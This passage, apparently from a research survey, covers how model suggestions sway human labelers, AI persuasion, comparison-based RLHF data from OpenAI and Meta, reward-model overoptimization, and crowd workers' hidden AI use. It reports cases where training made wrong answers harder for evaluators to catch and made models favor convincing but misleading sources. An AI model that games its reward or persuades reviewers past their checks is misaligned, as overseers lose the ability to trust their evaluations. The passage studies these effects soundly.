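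### Labeling with and without a suggestion

Every evaluator in the experiment by Wen and colleagues saw a model's answer. Measuring the effect of seeing one requires a comparison group that labels the same material without it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) made this comparison in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations.

The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccines and life during COVID-19. Annotators decided which of 20 themes each excerpt touched on, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without seeing GPT-4's choices. Three other groups saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, one as a list of "suggested tags", one as the same list with a note that it came from AI, and one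 as highlighted options in the form.

Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose about 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the form presented them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not meaningfully reduce their influence. Highlighting GPT-4's choices in advance raised the share that all five annotators endorsed from 8% to 38%.

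These figures describe majority votes, which can magnify a shared influence. If each of five annotators, working alone, has a 40% chance of choosing a certain theme, a majority will choose it 32% of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's chance to 70%, the majority will choose it 84% of the time, so a shift of 30 points in each person becomes 52 points in the vote. Adding annotators helps correct random mistakes, but it makes this problem worse if they have all seen the same suggestion.

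Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels as an answer key to grade the models, as researchers often do. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. For Llama 3.1, tested in the same way with its own suggestions, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

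The conclusions about the conversations changed too. The unassisted group applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while people who had seen GPT-4's list applied it to 19. A health department reading the second set of labels would think residents cared much more about data than one reading the first set.

GPT-4's suggestions didn't save annotators time, which is the usual reason for showing them. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, perhaps partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Those who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unassisted group, so they hadn't stopped reading the excerpts.

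Schroeder and colleagues chose a task with room for interpretation, and they note that crowd workers may be easier to sway than specialists. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 participants check suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports, a task with definite answers. The researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong, so they could count both undercorrection (leaving a wrong suggestion in place) and overcorrection (changing a correct one).

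Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions, because accepting a suggestion took less work. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured a week earlier. Skeptics caught more errors than enthusiasts. Recruiting more skeptics would therefore reduce the influence of suggestions, but it wouldn't remove it.

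### How strong the pull can be

The models in these annotation studies are now old. Newer evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint that has since been revised. It compared AI systems with expert human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The experts tried to persuade ordinary survey participants.

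In the first three of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, randomly chosen laypeople raised agreement by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and preparing for about eight hours. The AI systems raised agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. A coaching tool that let debaters practice against the AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

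The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

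These participants weren't labelers. They gave opinions on policy, which has no answer key, while talking to a system instructed to change their minds. A labeler is asked to judge an answer, may be able to look things up, and usually reads text from a model that wasn't told to persuade her. So the 4.6-point figure can't be applied to labeling. The finding about volume is more relevant, because a labeler typically receives a long answer all at once, with more claims than she has time to check. If volume persuades labelers too, training on their judgments could favor longer and denser answers whether or not the extra claims are true.

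The AI's influence also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. This is mildly reassuring about labelers who saw a model's answers long ago, though someone who reads such answers every working day has little time to forget them. The fading doesn't help with the answer a labeler is currently looking at, because she records her label before the effect wears off.

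### Telling correction from capture

Labelers are often right to move toward a model's answer. A tired labeler may misread a table, and a suggestion can prompt her to check it again. Beck and colleagues note that human review of machine suggestions can be cheaper than labeling by hand and more accurate than the machine alone. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, people choosing among 20 themes may have overlooked some that GPT-4 found. If so, the assisted labels would be better, and GPT-4's score of 0.47 would be too low.

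A labeler's agreement with the model doesn't show whether seeing its answer made her more accurate. Agreement rises when the model corrects her mistakes, but also when she gives up a right answer for the model's wrong one. Agreement among labelers has a similar problem, because seeing the same suggestion pulls them all toward it. Beck and colleagues warn that studies which use such agreement as their measure may therefore overestimate quality. Checking the labels against a second model's doesn't help much either. Llama's labels scored 0.62 when Schroeder and colleagues graded them against GPT-4's, but only 0.44 against those of unassisted people, so the two models may well share the same misreadings.

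A simple calculation shows what a developer would need to know. Take questions with two possible answers, and suppose that the labeler and the model make their mistakes independently. Alone, the labeler is right with probability *a*, and the model is right with probability *p*. Let *c* be the share of her mistakes that she corrects when the model is right, and *k* the share of her right answers that she gives up when the model is wrong. Her accuracy after seeing the model's answer is

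*a* + *p*(1 − *a*)*c* − (1 − *p*)*a**k*.

The second term is correction and the third is capture. If she gives way equally often in both cases (*c* = *k*), exposure improves her labels exactly when the model is more accurate than she is. The table uses a labeler who is right 80% of the time and gives way in 60% of disagreements.

| | Model right on 90% | Model right on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler's accuracy, alone → exposed | 80% → 86% | 80% → 68% |
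| Agreement with the model, alone → exposed | 74% → 90% | 56% → 82% |
| Model's errors that she catches, alone → exposed | 80% → 32% | 80% → 32% |

Seeing the model's answer steeply raises the labeler's agreement with it in both columns, but improves her labels in one and makes them worse in the other. Even where her labels improve, she catches far fewer of the model's errors, the errors a developer most wants labels to reveal. Without seeing the answer, though, she wrongly contradicts the better model on 180 of 1,000 questions, compared with 72 after seeing it.

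The experiment by Wen and colleagues measured this last row directly. With the task-specific reward model, the share of errors that evaluators caught on the reading task fell from 59% to 35%. Training changed the arguments in a way that increased capture, so a developer who measures *c* and *k* once can't assume they will hold for the next version of the model.

To estimate how often a model's answer corrects labelers and how often it misleads them, a developer needs labels from people who haven't seen the answer and an answer key made independently of the model. One approach, used in studies of the weight of advice, is to have each labeler answer first, then show her the model's answer and record any change. Comparing the two answers with the key shows whether the change was for the better, and the first answer can still be used as a label made without seeing the model's. Another approach,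 used by Beck and colleagues, is to plant suggestions known to be wrong and count how many the labelers accept.

For questions of interpretation, the reference answers have to come from people who are better placed to know. In New York, community workers had devised the themes and labeled excerpts themselves before any model was involved. If careful labels of that kind agreed more with the people who saw GPT-4's suggestions, the suggestions would have helped, but if they agreed more with the people who worked alone, the suggestions would have replaced the community's interpretation with GPT-4's.

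## From written answers to comparisons: OpenAI's summarizers and Llama 2

Between 2020 and 2023, developers of language models moved most of their human labeling from writing answers to comparing model-written ones. They did this because comparisons took less time, people began to prefer the models' answers to human ones, and reward models needed judgments of the kind of text they would later score. However, unlike answers written from the question alone, comparisons are not independent of model outputs.

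### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. Reddit users often end a long post with their own short summary, so reference summaries were available for free. After filtering, the dataset had 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The users who wrote these summaries couldn't have seen the model's attempts, but they also hadn't been trained to summarize well.

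Stiennon and colleagues gave several reasons for not stopping at supervised fine-tuning. This training doesn't distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from unimportant ones, such as the choice of a different synonym. It also teaches the model to give some probability to every kind of summary in the data, including the bad ones. Finally, the model continues text written by people during training but continues its own text in use, so an early mistake can lead it into situations that its training didn't cover.

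OpenAI's researchers therefore collected about 65,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them and used it for reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred summaries from the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the posters 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, the figure was only 43%. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. It had learned to write longer summaries, but labelers still preferred them about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length.

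These figures are weak evidence of what a capable writer could do. Labelers gave the top mark for overall quality to 45% of the larger model's summaries but only 23% of the posters'. In a second dataset, of news articles, they even preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, so their experiment doesn't show whether comparisons beat good written answers or only mediocre ones.

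### The same labelers write and compare

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran the missing test in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. The task was to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries until only one was left. The test used passages from the beginnings of books, and the same trained labelers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons.

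A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Written answers therefore helped at first but added less and less, and comparisons became more useful to collect once the model could do the basic task.

Comparisons were also quicker to make than demonstrations. Labelers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. They usually compared three summaries of the same passage in pairs, so they didn't have to reread the passage for each comparison. Including reading time, a comparison took 1.8 minutes and a demonstration took 6.5. At these rates, 20,000 demonstrations take about 2,170 hours, while the 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons used to train the better model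 take about 1,380.

Comparisons worked better even though each one carries less than one bit of information, while a demonstration may carry thousands. This is probably because most of the information in a written summary reflects wording choices that hardly affect its quality. A comparison shows only which summary is better, which is what the model still has to learn. This result is the clearest evidence from these years for the move to comparisons, though it comes from one task, one model size and one round of reinforcement learning.

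On average, models still wrote significantly worse summaries of whole books than people did. In OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues assigned two labelers to each of 40 popular books from 2020. Each labeler read the book, which took over 12 hours on average, wrote a summary, and rated the other labeler's summary and the models'. Human summaries averaged about 6 out of 7, a score the best model earned only 5% of the time.

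The method also exposed labelers to model output in a less obvious way. Above the lowest level, labelers usually worked from the model's summaries because human-written ones would have cost too much. A labeler writing a demonstration there hadn't seen the model's answer to her own task, but nearly everything she knew about that part of the book came from the model. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand for a dance, and the model, which lacked the context, summarized this as a marriage proposal. A labeler who had only that summary would have repeated the mistake in her own words.

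### Answers with sources

OpenAI's next system, *WebGPT*, answered questions by searching the web. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons, nearly all for questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. Demonstrators searched the web, quoted passages from the pages they found and wrote answers based on those passages, using essentially the same browser as the model.

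A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10. Comparisons therefore saved only about a third of the time, compared with nearly three quarters for passages from novels, probably because labelers had more to check. Before choosing an answer, they could rate how trustworthy each source was and mark how well the sources supported each claim.

Judges preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The 56% figure is more informative because the demonstrators were paid contractors, most of them with a degree, who worked with tools and criteria similar to the model's.

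| Model | Human-written text | How often people preferred the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 1.3 billion parameters | Posters' own summaries | 61% |
| Reddit summaries, 6.7 billion, adjusted for length | Posters' own summaries | About 65% |
| WebGPT | Highest-voted Reddit answers | 69% |
| WebGPT | Answers by trained contractors | 56% |

But the judges relied on evidence that the model had selected. Nakano and colleagues asked them only to decide whether the claims had support from a reliable source or were common knowledge, not to research the facts independently, which would have been difficult and subjective. They warned that this approach rewards a model for picking sources that labelers find convincing, even when those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole, and they saw early signs of this happening.

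By 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, written answers had become only the first stage of a longer process.

### Why Meta stopped collecting written answers

For Llama 2 (2023), Touvron and colleagues at Meta began supervised fine-tuning with public data, then set aside millions of those examples in favor of a much smaller, higher-quality set they had commissioned. They stopped collecting after 27,540 written answers.

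To check the quality of this data, they compared 180 of the human answers with samples from the model trained on the data. To their surprise, the samples were often competitive with the human answers, so they moved their annotation effort to comparisons. They collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every written answer, in 14 weekly batches, the first with 5,561 and the last with 249,356.

The check was weak evidence for such a large change. Touvron and colleagues don't report how often the model's samples were as good as the human-written answers, or whether the readers knew which were which. Even in a blind test, if readers had preferred the model's answer in half of 180 pairs, the margin of error would have been about 7 percentage points either way. That is precise enough for deciding how to spend an annotation budget, but not for concluding that the model had nothing left to learn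 from answers written by people.

### Can people judge better than they can write?

Touvron and colleagues also made a general argument for comparisons. Annotators differ in how well they write, and a model trained on their answers learns from the bad ones as well as the good. It also can't outperform the most skilled annotators. Annotators arguably differ less when they compare answers, and the reward model soon learns to give the worst answers low scores. The model may also produce answers that even the best annotators wouldn't have written, and people can still recognize these as better. Touvron and colleagues concluded that written data may no longer be the gold standard.

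Some evidence suggests that a model learns its writers' faults and that comparisons help remove them. Touvron and colleagues found that the worst answers gradually disappeared over successive versions of Llama 2. However, they scored the answers with their own reward model, which was also the training target. When they used GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, it chose the latest version over ChatGPT more than 60% of the time, a smaller lead than their own reward models gave it.

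The claim about a ceiling is less secure. In the Reddit experiment, labelers gave the top mark to 20% of the summaries by the supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 23% of the posters' own. By this measure, the model was slightly worse than its average writer and far from the best one. Nakano and colleagues also note that a model trained only on demonstrations might beat its demonstrators by being less noisy. If each writer makes different mistakes, a model that learns what their answers have in common may make fewer.

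WebGPT's design is further evidence against a strict ceiling. Its best version used no reinforcement learning. A model trained on demonstrations wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. Judges preferred the chosen answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. The answers that beat the demonstrators' therefore came from a model trained for the task only on the demonstrators' work. The demonstrations limited the model's typical answer more than its best one, and the comparisons trained the reward model to find the better ones.

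Labelers who compared two answers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, both for Reddit summaries and for WebGPT. No comparable figure exists for how much their written answers differed in quality, and none of these studies measured whether people agree more when they compare than when they write.

The argument depends most on the claim that people can judge answers they couldn't have written, which is also its least supported claim. A preference rate measures which answers people like, not whether they are right to like them. Judges preferred WebGPT's answers to those of its demonstrators, but on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, only 75% of its answers were true, and it fell short of human performance. This result doesn't refute the claim, because the questions differed from the ones WebGPT had trained on. But it is consistent with the later experiment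 by Wen and colleagues, in which approval of a model's answers rose while their accuracy hardly changed.

The comparison with painting works best for matters of taste. A reader may recognize the better of two poems without being able to write a good one. But a person who can't work out a tax bill usually can't tell which of two figures is correct, unless one comes with steps she can follow. People can judge beyond their own ability when checking an answer is easier than producing it, and how often that is true varies by subject. Touvron and colleagues asked annotators for one overall judgment of helpfulness, which combines style with accuracy, so we can't separate the two in their results.

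The Llama 2 team also didn't train a version of the model on a much larger set of written answers, so they couldn't compare using labor to write answers with using the same labor to compare outputs. Of the projects described here, only the one by Wu and colleagues made that comparison.

### What a reward model learns from a pair

Once a developer relies on comparisons, it matters which answers people compare, because of the ranking loss, the formula that trains the reward model. The loss for a pair is −log σ(*d*), where *d* is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. The slope of the loss is −(1 − σ(*d*)), so the push to change the scores is proportional to the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 12% when the preferred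 answer leads by 2 points and 88% when it trails by 2. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the reward model gets wrong.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. If the reward model added 100 points to the score of every answer to a prompt, the loss would stay the same, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers. Stiennon and colleagues had to choose a zero point, and they used the average score of the human reference summaries. For the same reason, a reference answer on its own can't train a reward model with this formula.

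For Llama 2, annotators also recorded how much better the chosen answer was. Touvron and colleagues used these ratings to set a margin *m*, which they subtracted from the score difference *d*, changing the loss to −log σ(*d* − *m*). In one version the margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a near tie. A significantly better answer that leads by 2 points then has a loss of 1.31 instead of 0.13, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Average accuracy on the helpfulness test rose only slightly, from 62.5% to 62.9% with these margins and to 63.0% with smaller ones.

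### Why accuracy falls when the answers change

The ranking loss tests a reward model only on the pairs in its training data, and a rule that works for those pairs can fail on other answers. Suppose labelers want more detail up to about 200 words and find anything longer tedious. Write *L* for the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and let the labelers' score be 4*L* − *L*². The first version of the language model writes answers of between 50 and 150 words. From comparisons of those answers, the reward model learns the rule that the score is 2*L*.

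| Length of answer | Labelers' score | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 1.75 | 1 |
| 150 words | 3.75 | 3 |
| 250 words | 3.75 | 5 |
| 350 words | 1.75 | 7 |

Between 50 and 150 words, the rule ranks every pair correctly. It also gives the right probability for the shortest and longest answers, since a 2-point lead means an 88% chance that labelers prefer the longer one. Reinforcement learning then makes the answers longer, because longer answers score higher. Once the answers reach 250 to 350 words, the reward model gives the longest an 88% chance of beating the shortest, but labelers would prefer the shortest 88% of the time.

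Comparisons of the new, longer answers would reveal the problem at once, but more comparisons of short answers wouldn't, because the rule is correct for all of them. Training favors answers with high scores, so the answers tend to shift toward ones that the reward model scores too generously.

Real reward models have a similar bias toward length. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits. When the edits also made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

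In another experiment, they trained a series of models against an early reward model, each more strongly than the last, and asked labelers to compare the models' summaries with the human references. Light training improved the summaries. With stronger training, labelers liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

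The usual penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned starting point can delay this. In the version used by Stiennon and colleagues, the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log( π_new(*y* | *x*) / π_start(*y* | *x*) ),

where *r* is the reward model's score and π is the probability that each version of the model gives to the answer. With their β of 0.05, an answer that training has made 1,000 times as likely loses about 0.35 points. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to text that the reward model has learned to judge. However, it also limits how far the model can improve, so it reduces the need for new comparisons without removing it.

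Nakano and colleagues may have had the same problem. They used the same reward model for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of 64 answers, but reinforcement learning gave the smaller improvement. One of several possible reasons they suggest is that they had trained the reward model mainly on answers from the imitating model and on answers picked from several attempts. Reinforcement learning produces different kinds of answers, so it may have exploited the reward model more easily.

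Automatic measures that don't learn from comparisons can fail in the same way. ROUGE scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human reference. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the feedback-trained model. The reward model was still right on 62% of such pairs. The human references hadn't changed, but counting shared words no longer helped to rank the model's better summaries. (More capable programs can compare an answer with a reference by its meaning.)

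### Why new comparisons need exposed labelers

This is why Meta kept collecting comparisons of the latest versions of Llama 2. Annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between answers from two variants of the model. When one variant was the previous version, the same choices also let Meta test whether the new one was better.

There is good reason to collect fresh comparisons, but Touvron and colleagues didn't measure how much these helped. They checked their reward scores against a more general reward model trained on public datasets and saw no sign that the two were diverging. They suggest that the regular updates may have prevented divergence, but they published no results for a reward model that stopped receiving new data, so the suggestion remains untested.

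New comparisons also became harder as the model improved. In later batches, annotators increasingly rated the better answer as only negligibly better, or were unsure. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choice on 80.7% of pairs with a significantly better answer, but on only 54.7% of pairs rated negligibly better or unsure. For Reddit summaries, agreement between labelers and researchers was lowest, at about 65%, when the least proficient labelers compared two varied samples from the same feedback-trained model. When two answers are almost equally good, a confident tone or some extra detail may decide the choice. The comparisons that developers most need to keep a reward model up to date may therefore be the ones that the model's style can influence most.

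An unexposed labeler can't supply these comparisons, because she would have to read the model's latest answers to make them.

A developer could try to avoid the problem by pairing each human reference with a model's answer and assuming that the human one is better, so that nobody has to read the model's answer. That assumption would usually have matched people's judgments of summaries of whole books in 2021, but WebGPT's judges preferred the model's answers 56% of the time. A reward model trained this way might also learn to recognize human writing instead of good writing. Its training data would include no direct judgments between two of the model's own answers, which is the kind of comparison it has to make in reinforcement learning.

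### Comparisons of other models' answers

A compromise is to train the reward model only on comparisons of answers from other sources, such as people, older models or other companies' models.

Touvron and colleagues tested several reward models on comparisons of Llama 2's answers and on public datasets. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model gave the higher score to the answer that human annotators preferred, so random guessing would get 50.

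| Reward model | Meta's helpfulness test | Anthropic's helpfulness data | Stanford's forum data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8 | 66.8 | 75.7 |
| Open Assistant | 53.8 | 67.7 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4, asked to choose | 58.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Meta's safety model | 56.2 | 55.4 | 65.2 |
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2 | 72.0 | 80.0 |

The two outside reward models were hardly better than guessing on Meta's test, while Meta's own helpfulness model was right on 63.2% of pairs. Guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time, so Meta's model beat it by 13.2 points and Open Assistant's by only 3.8.

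But the source of the answers is only one possible explanation. SteamSHP-XL and Open Assistant's model are built on much smaller language models than Meta's largest, which has 70 billion parameters. Their training labels also came from people who followed different instructions, or none, and who may therefore have judged the same answers differently.

Meta's safety model suggests how much guidelines can matter. It came from the same company and model family, and most of its training data was comparisons of Llama 2's answers and a public dataset on harmlessness. Only about 10% of the data concerned helpfulness. On the helpfulness test it scored 56.2%, 7 points below the helpfulness model and also below GPT-4, which was not trained on Meta's comparisons. Training on Llama 2's answers was not enough when the labels measured something other than helpfulness.

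The difference in size doesn't explain everything either. SteamSHP-XL was only 4.3 points behind Meta's helpfulness model on Stanford's data, but 10.4 points behind on Meta's test. If size were the only cause, it should have been far behind on both. To isolate the effect of on-policy data, Meta would have needed to train the same reward model, under the same guidelines, on comparisons of other models' answers. Without that experiment, the gap of about 10 points is best read as the combined effect of several differences.

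Other results are more encouraging for the compromise. Stiennon and colleagues trained their larger reward model only on Reddit summaries, but it agreed with labelers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, nearly as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). Touvron and colleagues first trained their reward models on public comparisons while they collected their own. They saw no harm from keeping the public data later, and thought it might make the reward model harder to exploit. Roughly half of the final training data for the helpfulness reward model came from public datasets and Meta's safety comparisons.

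Older data can also preserve skills that a model would otherwise lose. At first, Meta trained each new version only on the best answers from the previous version, and the third version became worse at writing rhymes. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions largely solved the problem. Meta changed the answers that the model imitated, not the comparisons, but the result is still a reason to keep some older outputs.

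The compromise breaks the feedback loop between a model and its own labels, but it offers less protection if the other models are closely related to the one in training, because their answers may persuade people in the same ways.

Training a reward model on comparisons of other models' answers doesn't stop it from learning what persuades people in general. If labelers favor confident answers from other models, the reward model will score confident answers higher, and reinforcement learning will train the new model to give them. The general reward model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had learned from comparisons of many different models, and training against it still made wrong answers harder to catch. In the repaired run by Chandna and colleagues, the same kind of reward model led to higher accuracy. Both experiments used comparisons from other sources, and access to the evidence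 seems to have mattered more.

A developer could combine the two kinds of comparison by training the reward model only on comparisons of other models' answers and testing it on a small set of comparisons of the current model's answers. Meta already held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models. A sharp fall in accuracy on such a set would show that the reward model no longer matched people's judgments of the latest answers. The labelers who made the test set could still be persuaded by the model's answers, but their labels wouldn't enter the training data. This protection would weaken if the developer also used the test results to choose which version of the model to keep.

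## Keeping answer writers away from AI: Dolly and crowd workers

Reference answers are independent of a model only if the people who write them work without AI. In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a software company asked thousands of its employees to write answers without AI. That summer, researchers estimated that about a third of crowd workers used a language model for a short writing task when nobody told them not to.

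### How Databricks collected 15,000 answers

Databricks, a data and AI software company, released the language model Dolly 2.0 in April 2023. The company's employees wrote the 15,015 records, mostly pairs of a prompt and an answer, used to fine-tune the model. The first version of Dolly was trained on a dataset that a Stanford team had produced with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms forbid using such output to build competing products. Databricks kept AI text out of the new dataset for that legal reason, and the answers' independence from AI output was a by-product.

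Employees wrote in eight categories, including brainstorming, summarizing and answering questions about a passage. Databricks told them not to use generative AI for prompts or answers, and not to take information from the web, except from Wikipedia for some categories. From the halfway point, they could also answer colleagues' questions, but only ones they could reasonably expect to get right. This rule probably improved accuracy, but it also let people skip hard questions, which isn't possible when questions are drawn at random, as they are for a counterfactual oracle.

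The staff were busy, so the company turned the work into a contest. According to Qiita's *Free Dolly* (2023), a Japanese translation of the company's announcement, the top 20 labelers won prizes, and a nightly leaderboard helped bring in more than 15,000 results in a week. Mike Conover, an engineer on the project, told the podcast Latent Space that chief executive Ali Ghodsi emailed thousands of people twice a day to urge them on. Nellis and Hu reported in *Databricks releases free data for training AI models for commercial use* that Ghodsi estimated the cost of gathering and vetting the data at millions of dollars. If the total was $2 million, at the low end of that estimate, each record cost about $133.

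Conover thought his colleagues had a good reason to do the work properly, because they wanted their company's model to be useful. But a contest also rewards shortcuts. In the dataset's documentation, Databricks doesn't describe any check for whether people had used ChatGPT.

### Errors in the human answers

Databricks kept its guidelines short so that more people would finish the task, and warned that this might have made the records less consistent. According to Argilla's *databricks-dolly-15k-curated-multilingual*, a corrected edition of the dataset, the "context" field was meant for the passage an answer should draw on, but some employees used it to show where they had found their answer. As a result, the passage was sometimes shorter than its summary or unrelated to it. The new edition corrects more than 400 records. Databricks also removed entries in which the answer was identical to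 the prompt.

Other records were wrong. *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset*, by He, Garg and Mueller, lists answers that give Rio de Janeiro as the capital of Brazil and include a "snack" among the reptiles. All three work for Cleanlab, which sells the tool they used. Their examples don't show how common such errors are.

Cleanlab's tool is a language model that scores the trustworthiness of each human answer, and some of the answers it scored low were defensible. One employee had written that the world celebrates Hindi Diwas on January 10, which is the date of World Hindi Day. He et al. correct this to September 14, the date of India's national celebration. A developer who removes every low-scoring answer lets the model's judgments shape the dataset, even if every writer avoided AI.

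The choice of writers also limited the data. Ghodsi acknowledged in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) that his staff were mostly male and included very few doctors or musicians. Correcting individual records would not fill gaps in what the whole group knew.

### How often crowd workers used AI

Crowd workers do small tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They usually earn a fixed sum per task, so a tool that halves the time a task takes doubles their hourly pay.

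For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarize a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words. They gave no instructions about AI. Other workers had done a similar task for a study published in 2019, so the researchers had summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed.

GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognized only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT, so they trained a small classifier for this task. They used 128 of the old human summaries, the 16 original abstracts and 320 summaries by ChatGPT. The classifier was 99% accurate on test examples. It rated 21 of 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be AI-written, and 15 (33%) as more than 98% likely. Because there were so few summaries, the confidence intervals for these two estimates together range from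 20% to 61%.

Records of what workers typed and pasted, which the classifier was not given, supported its labels. Workers typed five of the summaries entirely in the form, and the classifier labeled all five as human. The other 41 included some pasted text, but this alone is weak evidence of AI use because many workers pasted phrases from the abstract. Pasting was more suspicious in the 13 summaries that had little overlap with the abstract, and the classifier labeled ten of these as AI-written.

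### What instructions and blocked copying achieved

In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task in July 2023 with 168 workers on Prolific. They again gave no instructions about AI and estimated that about a third of the workers used it. They then randomly divided 720 workers among nine versions of the task. They asked some workers to use their own words and explicitly told others not to use ChatGPT or similar tools. Some saw the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy as text, and others couldn't copy or paste. The table shows the estimated share of AI use in each group.

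| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

An explicit ban combined with either obstacle cut estimated AI use by a little over 40%. Politely asking people to use their own words had no clear effect.

Workers reported much less AI use than the classifier estimated. After the task, the researchers asked whether they had used AI and promised that admitting it wouldn't affect their pay or their account. When workers were neither asked to avoid AI nor hindered from using it, 15.8% admitted using it. With the explicit ban alone, only 3.0% did, although the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. A developer who relied on the workers' reports would think the ban had almost solved the problem.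 Each group had about 80 people, so these figures are rough.

Veselovsky and colleagues also looked for near-certain signs of AI use. Text copied from ChatGPT's website sometimes ended in four blank lines, and some workers finished in less time than it would take to read the abstract at 400 words a minute and type the summary at 80. For a 400-word abstract and a 100-word summary, that would take two and a quarter minutes. They found such signs for 31 workers, only 11 of whom admitted using AI.

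The ban may also have lowered the quality of the summaries. Those that the classifier labeled as AI-written kept 40.1% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31.2% for those it labeled as human, though the AI-labeled summaries were also much more alike. Even among summaries labeled as human, the explicit ban lowered the share of key terms kept by 6.2%. Workers may have written worse summaries when they couldn't get help. Or the classifier may have missed some AI use in the other groups, in which case the ban removed the AI's contribution without making people's own work worse.

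For short answers, a developer can tolerate some cheating by asking several people the same question. Suppose five people answer independently and the developer keeps the majority's answer. If each has a 27.6% chance of using AI, three or more will use it on about 13% of questions. If the chance is 15.9%, this falls to about 3%, so measures that roughly halve individual use prevent about three quarters of the cases where most of the five use AI. However, the developer has to pay for five answers to get one, and the method doesn't work for essays, because no two people write the same thing.

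### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

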